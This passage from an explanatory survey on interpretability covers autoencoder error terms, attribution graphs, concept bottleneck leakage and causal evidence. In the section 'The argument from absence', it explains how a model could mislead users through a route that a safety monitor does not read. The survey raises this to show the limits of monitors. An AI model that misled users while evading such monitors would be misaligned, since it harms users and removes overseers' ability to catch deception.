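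The comparison with neurons is less favourable than it looks because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector of unexplained numbers. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards, which left the earlier layers intact. The circuit they labelled by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the part of the mechanism people could read in detail accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

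A feature can point in a concept's direction but stay inactive when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested autoencoders on a toy model with known concepts. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features that closely matched a concept's direction never became active when the concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Whatever such a feature fails to capture must end up in other features or in the error term.

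### Scoring an attribution graph

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a larger-scale method in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs using learned features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a single prompt, they drew an attribution graph that connects the prompt's tokens to the answer through the active features. Error nodes in the graph represent the part of the MLP outputs that the features don't reproduce.

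Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that runs from the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence.

Suppose the answer gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.7 of its input from the prompt and 0.3 from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score averages 0.8 and 0.7 with weights of 1 and 0.8, which gives about 0.76.

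On one example prompt, the graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With ordinary transcoders, whose features each contribute to a single layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. Letting each feature contribute to many layers brought the largest improvement overall. Adding more features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

Graphs with every active node are too large to read, so the researchers prune them. For another prompt, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The diagrams in the article are simpler still, and the researchers chose not to score them because they leave out necessary but uninteresting steps, such as recognising that the prompt is a maths problem.

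Both scores add up the absolute sizes of effects inside the graph, so they don't show whether the features push the answer in the right direction. A completeness score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the features would reproduce 80 per cent of the behaviour. The graph also holds attention patterns fixed, so neither score counts the computation that determines which tokens each head attends to. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph of this kind would leave out that step.

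The researchers therefore checked their graphs by intervening on the real model. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of how strongly the first influenced the second had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of removing the first. When they disturbed the model and its imitation in the same way, the changes were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences compounded over later layers.

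A later approach avoids the error term by returning to neurons, which are part of the model itself and don't need to be reconstructed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of individual neurons can also be small. However, the meaning of each node is harder to establish when the nodes are neurons. Human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues found neurons much less interpretable than features.

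### Missing features and combined effects

Enlarging the dictionary of features can reduce the error term, but not every added feature helps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger autoencoder one at a time into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained similar information.

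Larger GPT-2 dictionaries contained features that smaller ones missed, across sizes from 768 to 12,288 features. As with the J-lens, a concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, since the concept may be in the error term.

Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. A small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate one feature instead of two. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, enlarging a dictionary might replace "spider" with "spider in a web". The error would shrink, but the new variable would no longer separate the concept from the clue.

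Even when a list of features is good, the features' individual effects may not sum to their combined effect. Ma, Mei and Sala (*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, 2026) kept or removed the 16 most active features on each prompt in different combinations and measured the model's response. They calculated how much of the variation in the response was left unexplained by the best-fitting sum of individual effects.

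In the earlier network with $Y = 3Z + U + 2ZU$, the four combinations of $Z$ and $U$ give outputs of 0, 3, 1 and 6. The best sum of individual effects predicts −0.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 5.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 each time. Its squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the outputs is 5.25, so it leaves about 5 per cent of the variance unexplained. Yet the interaction contributes 2 of the 6 units of output when both variables are on. The unexplained share can therefore be small even when an interaction matters a good deal to one particular comparison.

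Individual effects usually predicted the ranking of combinations well. Across 18 pairings of a model with a behaviour, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.978, and including pairs of features raised it to 0.996. Predictions were much less accurate for steering, when Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 feature directions to a model that was answering exam questions. The correlation was 0.59 using individual effects and 0.78 with pairs included. Ma and colleagues held the error term fixed throughout, so these figures measure how the chosen features work together and don't show how much those features leave out.

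### Sampling error and certified estimates

These scores all come from a limited number of prompts and interventions, and many studies report them without indicating how much they might change with another sample. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a score as the average over a stated population and gives guaranteed bounds on it. The researcher must specify how to draw the inputs and the interventions, and how to score each test from 0 to 1.

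If the researcher fixes the number of independent tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, so 1,000 tests give a margin of about 0.043. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore also uses confidence sequences, which are wide enough to hold at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest version ignores how much the scores vary. A version that adapts to their variation typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

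Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. The guarantee still holds if they choose how to sample each test before seeing its result, keep drawing some tests from the original population, and reweight the scores to match that population. If they test many circuits and report the best, they need wider limits to account for the selection.

In the name task, researchers scored a circuit by how much of the normal behaviour returned when they restored its heads in an altered run. With the adaptive version, 102 tests were enough to certify that a 13-head circuit's average score was at least 0.90, and 357 were enough for 0.95. The simpler version needed 1,875 tests to certify 0.90 and couldn't certify 0.95 within 2,000.

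A circuit of three name-mover heads passed the 0.90 threshold after 110 tests. These heads write the name to the output, so restoring them also restores the results of earlier steps that the circuit leaves out, such as detecting the repeated name. The certificate is valid for the score, but it does not establish that the score measures the right causal claim, which is a question of identification.

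The choice of interventions can change the result substantially. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept half of the units in one layer and tested whether this smaller version responded to interventions as the original did. The two agreed 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of receiving its value from another image, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

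Limiting each score to between 0 and 1 stops overshoots and undershoots from cancelling, but it also hides the overshoots. In the earlier example, where a circuit produced 6 on one prompt and 2 on the other instead of 4 on both, the scores become 1 and 0.5. Their average is 0.75, and the prompt on which the circuit overshot counts as a perfect match.

The guarantee also covers only the average score. An explanation with a certified score of at least 0.95 could still fail completely on one prompt in twenty, while GPT-2 small itself makes mistakes on fewer than one in a hundred prompts in the name task.

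## Models built to decide through named concepts

The tests described so far examine a finished network and check whether someone's explanation fits it. The alternative is to design the network so that its answer has to pass through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard design. One part of the model, $g$, turns the input $x$ into a short list of concept scores, and another part, $f$, computes the answer from those scores and nothing else:

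$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh et al., 2020) reports tests of bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an image and then decide using only those concepts. The models graded arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and identified 200 bird species from photos, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Deciding through concepts reduced accuracy little, if at all. On x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

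The design also lets people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite its score, and $f$ then recomputes the grade. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the x-ray error to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues stress that this intervenes on the model, not on the knee. Correcting a score for swelling might make the predicted grade more accurate even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

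### When the variable mediates but the concept does not

Once we fix the scores, changing the image can't change the answer, because $f$ doesn't take the image as input. The scores therefore completely mediate every behaviour, on every input and at every setting. As with a whole layer of a transformer, this follows from the architecture alone. However, the architecture doesn't guarantee that the scores represent the concepts they are named after.

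Suppose a model has to tell sparrows from finches using a single concept, "has wings". Both birds have wings, so both should score 1. Instead, $g$ gives every sparrow 0.71 and every finch 0.74, and $f$ outputs "finch" when the score is above 0.725, so the model is always right. The score is a complete mediator, since changing a sparrow's score to 0.74 changes the output to "finch". But the concept "has wings" can't mediate the answer, because it has the same value for both birds.

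This is leakage, which means the variable carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named for. Leakage also means that correcting the variable by hand can make the model less accurate. If someone sets "has wings" to its true value of 1, the model classifies every bird as a finch, and with equal numbers of each species its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Training $f$ and $g$ together encourages this kind of encoding when the list of concepts is incomplete. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is minus the logarithm of its score, so scoring a sparrow at 0.71 instead of 0.74 raises that penalty only from 0.30 to 0.34. The difference in scores lets $f$ tell the species apart, which can reduce the species penalty from 0.69 per photo, the value for guessing, almost to zero. Weighting the concept penalty more heavily doesn't remove the incentive, because $f$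 could learn to use a smaller gap. Adding a concept that distinguishes the two birds, such as a streaked breast, would remove most of the incentive.

### Experiments on leakage

Leakage can occur even when $g$ learns its concepts before training on the final task begins. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using data with no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Its accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the scores carried no information beyond the concepts. A score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary of a concept, and this distance differs between a one and an eight even though neither is a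 four.

Another experiment measured the effect of leaving out a concept. Each example had three independent yes-or-no properties, and the task was to say whether at least two were true. The model had concept scores for only two of the properties. Those two settle the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the model has to guess, so a model that used only the true concepts could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. With joint training, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent because each of the two scores had come to carry information about the missing property.

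In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared "soft" models, which pass on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, with "hard" models, which pass on only 0 or 1. On the bird photos, they counted the concepts as right only if all 112 were right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained jointly with a low weight on concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
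| Soft, parts trained separately | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted using earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first model was among the best at naming species but almost never predicted every concept correctly. Its accuracy fell when Havasi and colleagues gave it the true concept values. The 112 concepts are enough to identify every species here, so leakage can occur even when the list of concepts is complete. The hard models also had a more powerful $f$, which partly confounds their comparison with the soft models.

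### Remedies and what they cost

Hard concepts prevent the leakage in the sparrow example, since 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1, but they reduce accuracy whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. Enough hard concepts together can also carry more information than their names suggest. When Mahinpei and colleagues sorted images of digits by 100 random, meaningless yes-or-no rules, the true answers predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78 per cent accuracy. Soft scores for the same rules reached 92 per cent.

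Another remedy is to model how concepts relate. Havasi and colleagues' best hard model predicts concepts in sequence, so it can learn that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. Training it on the bird data took about four and a half hours, compared with under an hour for the soft models.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose designer specifies which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each answer. It was tested on ten kinds of clothing with eight broad concepts, such as "tops", that can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover. A model using only the true concepts can reach at most 60 per cent accuracy. The restricted model scored 57 per cent and an ordinary soft bottleneck scored 91, so at least 31 points of the ordinary model's score came from leakage. The restricted model took less than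 twice as long to train as the ordinary one, whereas some rival methods took up to 28 times as long. But someone has to know the right relations in advance, and a score below 60 doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a model can leak some information and still make enough mistakes to stay under the limit.

The third remedy is to add unnamed variables that $f$ can read alongside the concepts, so that they can carry the missing information. With these variables, the clothing model reached 92.4 per cent, almost the same as an unrestricted network. However, they also let information bypass the named concepts, which the bottleneck was meant to prevent. Nor do they always stop leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare variable for their missing property, the scores for the named concepts still carried information about that property.

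### How much of the decision goes through the extra channel?

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose measuring how often a model's answer stays the same when the channel's value is replaced by one that doesn't depend on the input. Even if the answer stays the same on every input, the channel can still affect the score. In the earlier network with $S = 3Z + U$, for example, $U$ carries a quarter of the effect but never changes the answer.

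Kalampalikis and colleagues instead calculate the concepts' share of the model's predictive power by averaging what the concepts contribute when added before the channel and after it. Suppose the concepts alone remove 60 units of error, the channel alone removes 90, and together they remove 92. The concepts contribute 60 if added first and 2 if added second, so their average is 31 and their share is 31/92, or 34 per cent. Kalampalikis and colleagues ask for more than 50 per cent, which would still let the channel supply nearly half.

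Havasi and colleagues' "completeness score" instead measures how much of the available information about the answer the concepts contain. Debot and Marra point out that a model can ignore its concepts and still get a perfect score of 1, which happens if $f$ reads only the channel and the channel merely re-encodes the concepts. As before, predictive completeness does not guarantee complete mediation.

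In the experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel. They did so even when adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts name both digits and so determine the sum. Penalising disagreement between the two runs reduced this reliance, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In one model of face photos, accuracy fell from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent.

The penalty lowers accuracy more when $f$ is too simple for the task. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two can express this rule, so a model with a linear $f$ has to get the combination from the channel, even though its list of concepts is complete.

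Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, applies this design on a much larger scale. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 concepts learned from labelled text, about 100,000 it discovered itself, and a residual for whatever remains. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says that the final step is linear, so each output score is an exact sum of contributions from these parts. A sparse autoencoder and its error term divide a model's internal state in the same way, except that in Steerling-8B the split is part of the model itself.

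The residual bypasses the concepts, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the case when it says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

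The linear final step answers part of this objection, because if "spider" contributes 2 points to the score for "8", removing that contribution lowers the score by 2. But the split into named concepts comes after the transformer has done most of its computation. The model could compute "8" earlier through a shortcut from "webs", and some information about that answer could then leak into the variable labelled "spider".

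### The case for benign leakage

In a position paper from June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The paper uses "leakage" broadly enough to include extra channels. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.
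2. With an incomplete list, a model that uses only the named concepts loses accuracy. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a bottleneck with very little leakage scored 47.6 per cent.
3. People won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability.
4. A useful model must therefore get some information about the answer from outside the named concepts.
5. This information does no harm to accuracy or to correction by hand if the model keeps it separate from what a correction overwrites.

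Leakage that fits the last premise is "benign", and it has to meet two conditions. Let $C$ be the true concepts, $Y$ the right answer, and $R$ the remainder of the model's representation, which corrections leave alone. The first condition is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Once we know the concepts, the remainder tells us as much about the answer as the whole input does. The paper calls this condition "sufficiency", but it concerns information, not causal sufficiency. The other condition, "localization", requires that the part overwritten when a concept is corrected carries that concept's own information about the answer. In the sparrow example, the model would store 1 for "has wings" in one place and its hint about the species in another.

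Correcting concepts by hand still works, on this account, if training also penalises wrong answers given when all the concepts have their true values. The reasoning is that the concepts' contribution is then fixed, so the model can reduce its errors further only by putting the missing information in $R$. Corrections must also leave $R$ intact. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a bird model with 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed variables. Its accuracy was 73.3 per cent and rose as concepts were corrected. Without the extra penalty, corrections had little effect on models of this type.

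The penalty directly encourages only the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the supplied concepts is simpler than re-encoding them elsewhere. One experiment supports this hypothesis. A network trained with the penalty, but not directly trained to predict concepts, still developed variables that tracked them fairly well.

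Critics of leakage object that it prevents users from reconstructing the model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model can fully explain an accurate prediction with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. As evidence, the paper compares the five largest weights for each species in the leaky model and in the bottleneck with little leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two copies of the bottleneck did. But 500 small weights can together affect a decision more than five large ones, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the decision the concepts account for.

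The defence succeeds as an argument about usefulness, but on this account the named concepts are not causally sufficient. If we clamp all 22 concepts in a model with benign leakage and change the photo, the answer can still change, and the first condition practically requires this. The 26-point gain in accuracy comes from information that the named concepts don't contain. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that a model might leak misleading shortcuts, or respond badly to corrections on unfamiliar inputs, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. To know whether a particular decision relied on such a shortcut, we still need to know what is in $R$.

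### Wrapping an existing model

Some researchers add concepts to a network that already works. In November 2026, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, introduced CCW-Net, which keeps a trained network frozen and reads its last hidden layer, $Z$. An encoder turns $Z$ into one vector $M_j$ per concept, and a new output stage computes an answer $\hat{Y}$ from these vectors alone:

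$$X \to Z \to M \to \hat{Y}$$

Nothing connects $Z$ directly to $\hat{Y}$, so the direct effect that bypasses the concept vectors is zero by construction. As in any bottleneck, this does not determine what information the vectors carry. The length of each vector represents whether its concept is present, while its direction can represent how the concept appears in context. Each vector has 16 numbers, which gives it ample capacity for leakage.

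Extra training penalties are meant to tie the output to the concepts that are present. One trains the model to produce the right output from those concepts alone. Another penalises any change in the output when an absent concept is switched on. Taken literally, the second penalty discourages the output changes that correcting concepts by hand relies on.

Rountree and colleagues measured the share of the effect on the output that came from concepts that were present. In a simulation where one aircraft follows another, the share was 94.5 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent without the penalties and 50.0 per cent for an earlier wrapper. In a related test, mislabelling 10 per cent of the concepts in training reduced the share from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent but barely changed the accuracy of the concept predictions. Accurate concept predictions are therefore poor evidence that the output depends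 on the concepts in the intended way.

However, a high share isn't evidence against leakage. The researchers compared situations that differed in one concept, such as climbing versus diving, and measured how much the vectors of the other concepts changed the output. The labels of those other concepts stayed the same, so any effect came from information in their vectors other than whether the concept was present. That information could be legitimate detail, such as how sharply the aircraft is turning, or leaked information about the climb.

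The wrapper can reveal only a limited amount about the original network. Changing a concept vector changes the wrapper's output but not the original's, because the original computes its answer from $Z$ and no arrow runs from $M$ to that answer. Koh and colleagues make the same point about networks that predict concepts and answers side by side, where editing the concepts has no effect on the answer.

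CCW-Net's training compares the wrapper's output with an expert's action or the correct species, so it doesn't require the wrapper to match the original network's output. On a driving task, the wrapper's average squared error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper, though both could complete the course.

If the wrapper replaces the original network, the wrapper is the model to explain, and its zero direct effect is a real property of the system in use. If the original network stays in control, the wrapper shows only that the original's last hidden layer, $Z$, contains enough information to do the task through these concept vectors. To support a claim about the original, researchers would have to show that both models give the same answers, including the same mistakes, and respond the same way to edits of $Z$. Even then, the original might compute its answers from $Z$ without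 using the concepts.

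## What a failure of sufficiency does to an interpretability claim

A concept can affect a model's answer without being causally sufficient for it. In the network with $S = 3Z + U$, for example, Z accounts for three-quarters of the effect. Whether the remaining quarter is a problem depends on what a researcher wants to claim about Z.

### Which claims survive a bypass

In this table, Z is an intermediate concept such as "spider", and researchers have just discovered a bypass path around it.

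| Claim | What it needs | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| This layer contains the concept | Accurate decoding on new inputs | Stands |
| The concept influences the answer | An intervention on the concept alone that changes the output | Stands |
| Changing the concept steers the model | A reliable change across the intended inputs | Stands where tested, though the bypass may limit the change |
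| The concept carries 75 per cent of the effect | Measurements of the total, direct and indirect effects | Stands if the measurements took in the bypass |
| This is how the model does it | Complete mediation by the named variables, with the right meanings | Fails, or shrinks to "this is part of how" |
| Nothing else played a part | No other active route, including routes that cancel out | Fails if the bypass was active |
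| Removing the concept stops the behaviour | No other route, backups included, that can produce the behaviour alone | Needs separate evidence |
| If the concept is absent, so is the behaviour | No input on which another route produces the behaviour without the concept, and a detector that never misses it | Needs separate evidence |

Claims that a concept is present, influential or useful for steering are about Z alone, so they don't depend on what U does. The claim "this is how the model does it" is about the whole computation from input to output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for such a claim. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's. For example, adding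 1, 3 and 5 from the left or from the right gives 9, but the partial sum is 4 from the left and 8 from the right, so only the first method can match a network that stores 4.

Researchers who compare only the intermediate variables they have named can find that every value matches and still miss a bypass. In the network with Y = U, where Z is an unused copy of X, the explanation X → Z → Y predicts both Z and Y correctly on every input. Intervening on Z reveals the mistake, because Y does not change.

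### The argument from absence

Claims about absence are especially important in safety monitoring. Suppose developers have found an internal variable for "mislead the user", and their monitor raises an alarm whenever it is active. On one run the monitor stays quiet, and they conclude that the model isn't misleading anyone. Their argument has three premises:

1. If the concept were active, the monitor would detect it.
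2. The model misleads users only when the concept is active.
3. The monitor detected nothing.

Causal sufficiency would support the second premise. If the concept completely mediates the behaviour, its value settles whether the model misleads the user, so the developers only have to check that an inactive concept goes with honest answers. Without complete mediation, that support disappears:

1. When complete mediation fails, two inputs can produce different behaviour even though the concept has the same value in both runs.
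2. That value could be zero.
3. The model could then mislead the user on one of those inputs while the concept is inactive.
4. Experiments showing that the concept influences misleading answers don't rule this out, because they can give the same results whether or not another route exists.
5. The concept's influence is therefore not enough to justify inferring honesty from its absence.

Suppose that in the network with Y = max(Z, U), Y is 1 when the model misleads the user. If Z and U are both copies of X on every test prompt, a monitor that reads Z catches every case in testing. But a new prompt that activates U and not Z gives Y = 1 without triggering the monitor. The developers could not have discovered this problem from the test results, because Z and U had the same value on every test prompt.

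A failure of sufficiency leaves the second premise unsupported, but not necessarily false. In the network with Y = min(Z, U), Z doesn't completely mediate the output, but the output is always 0 when Z is 0, so the monitor would be reliable. Developers could support the premise directly by removing the concept from many runs in which the model misleads the user and checking that the misleading behaviour stops. This test can be stricter than a monitor requires, because a model may have a backup that operates only when someone deletes Z. The behaviour would then continue after the deletion, even though it never occurs without Z in ordinary runs.

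The first premise can fail too. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether probes could recover a digit from a maths question at the last token of the prompt. Matched prompts, identical except for this digit, showed that it left a trace there. A probe using these prompts identified the digit at least 79 per cent of the time on average in each of four models. Ordinary probes, which use one prompt at a time, managed 12 to 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Training on about 45,000 questions raised their best result to only 52 per cent. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

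*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* declines to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour. One reason, which bears on the second premise, is that a harmful behaviour might become automatic and bypass the J-space if training reinforces it heavily enough. Another, which bears on the first, is that a plan whose main concept has no single-token name might not show up clearly in the lens. The paper recommends the lens as one auditing tool among several.

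### Three levels of evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's "causal ladder" of associations, interventions and counterfactuals to match interpretability claims to evidence. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Whether the model uses them to refuse |
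| Interventional | Does changing them change how often it refuses? | Whether they are the only mechanism, and whether the change works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a particular change have made it refuse? | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to say more than the evidence supported. For instance, papers described patching results with phrases such as "the circuit", which suggests that no other circuit performs the task. The researchers judged the strength of a claim largely by its verbs, and acknowledge that a word like "encodes" may just be a convention. The figure therefore measures how often the wording allows a stronger reading,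 not how often the findings are wrong.

They treat necessity as the counterfactual claim that the output on this prompt would have been different without this component. Removing the component and rerunning the prompt is easy, but it is difficult to decide what else to hold fixed during the second run and to show that the component represents the concept in question.

Reaching the top level doesn't exclude a bypass either. In the network with Y = (Z + U)/2, half of the effect goes through U, even though Z predicts the output, changing Z changes the output, and on any particular run a different Z would have produced a different output.

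### Stating the assumptions

Every causal claim of this kind depends on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a result supports one causal claim rather than its rivals. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state these assumptions openly. For a patching result to show that a circuit produces a behaviour, the circuit must include every relevant route, the patch must not activate a dormant one, and the chosen measure must capture the behaviour. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification" and that papers often report a good score instead of stating their assumptions.

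An audit covered ten papers from four areas of interpretability. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. In eight of the ten, the researchers relied wholly or partly on a score, such as faithfulness, without separating it from the assumptions behind the causal claim. A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. Two coders judged whether each paper substituted a score for the assumptions. The count was 19 under a strict rule for settling their disagreements and 26 under a permissive one.

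The audits are weaker evidence than these totals suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and had one person code them. They don't offer the results as estimates for the whole field. In the larger audit, the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They couldn't have seen a section in the main text, so their count of zero out of 30 is little evidence that such sections are missing.

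The coders also agreed poorly on some questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a score for them. When another coder repeated the disclosure ratings on the 30 papers, agreement with the settled labels was 0.08.

Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions of other work don't match the originals. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads in the study of GPT-2's name circuit, but the circuit has 26. They also record no test in that study that could have counted against its claim, although Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of their completeness test. Lin and Liu also criticise the study for not addressing a concern that, by their own account, Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

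They also wrongly claim that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only driver of the effect. Makelov and colleagues set out to show how that assumption can fail. These errors make the studies look less careful than they were.

The recommendation itself doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu ask researchers to:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
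3. List the assumptions, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

For the spider explanation, one assumption might be that patching "spider" doesn't also change a separate variable for webs. Researchers could test this on prompts about jumping spiders and webworms, which separate the two concepts. If the assumption failed, part of the measured effect might come from "webs". Lin and Liu recognise that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests rather than a completed checklist.

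### Comparison with chance

Some interpretability results can appear even when there is no mechanism behind them. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. They had tested so many regions that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. It adds its own demonstration, in which a probe on a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

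The suggested remedy is to run the same analysis on a system that lacks the proposed mechanism. Researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy. These comparisons test different things. For example, randomising all the weights tests whether the result depends on training, while randomising one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned.

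Twenty randomised copies of the model are enough for a basic test. Suppose a search finds a "spider" direction whose swaps succeed 60 per cent of the time in the trained model, and the same search does worse on every copy. If the trained model were no different from the copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first, or about 4.8 per cent. This comparison is more demanding than checking whether 60 per cent beats guessing, because it accounts for how well the search can fit a randomised network.

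Beating randomised networks still doesn't rule out a bypass. A trained network with Y = (Z + U)/2 would pass easily because its Z has a real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related problem, "overdetermination", where several routes are each enough to produce the behaviour. In the network with Y = max(Z, U), the explanations "Z turns the output on" and "U turns the output on" work equally well if researchers test only whether each variable can produce the output. Researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one, because they are equally simple.

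The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one, then using more varied interventions to narrow them down.

### Tests that assume an intermediate concept

Researchers often score interpretability methods by whether they find an intermediate concept known in advance. The J-lens study checked whether the expected concept appeared among the lens's top tokens. *R-Lens*, which modifies how the J-lens calculates its slopes, counts how often the concept appears in the top ten. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, R-Lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens showed it at layer 14.

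*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tests a lens that renders internal states as pictures. It uses 16 two-step questions that describe a concept without naming it, such as one asking which continent the biggest land animal lives on. At the last word of the description, the lens pictured the unnamed concept in at least two-thirds of the questions in each of the five models. Lenses that output words ranked the concept in their top ten for at most four questions per model.

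Both studies checked that the models could answer the two-step questions correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the expected concept. *REALHOP* (2026) makes the distinction precise for questions with supporting documents. A step is conceptually necessary if the documents don't support the answer without the evidence for that step. It is behaviourally necessary for a model if removing that evidence makes the model's answer wrong. A model may still answer correctly from memory or other clues, so a step can be conceptually necessary without being behaviourally necessary.

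*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) has the same issue with the question "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" It treats going through Justin Bieber as the correct strategy but acknowledges that a model might reach the answer, Pattie Mallette, without doing so. Similarly, *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes two sensible ways to get from Shanghai to Beijing, either through China or directly from the city to the capital.

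A benchmark that scores methods on whether they report an expected concept can rank them wrongly if the model sometimes bypasses that concept. Suppose a model uses the concept on 60 of 100 questions and takes a shortcut on the other 40, but the concept is readable on all 100. A perfect method for finding the concepts a model uses would report it 60 times and score 60 per cent, because the benchmark would count the other 40 answers as wrong. A probe that merely decodes the concept would score 100 per cent and rank above the better method.

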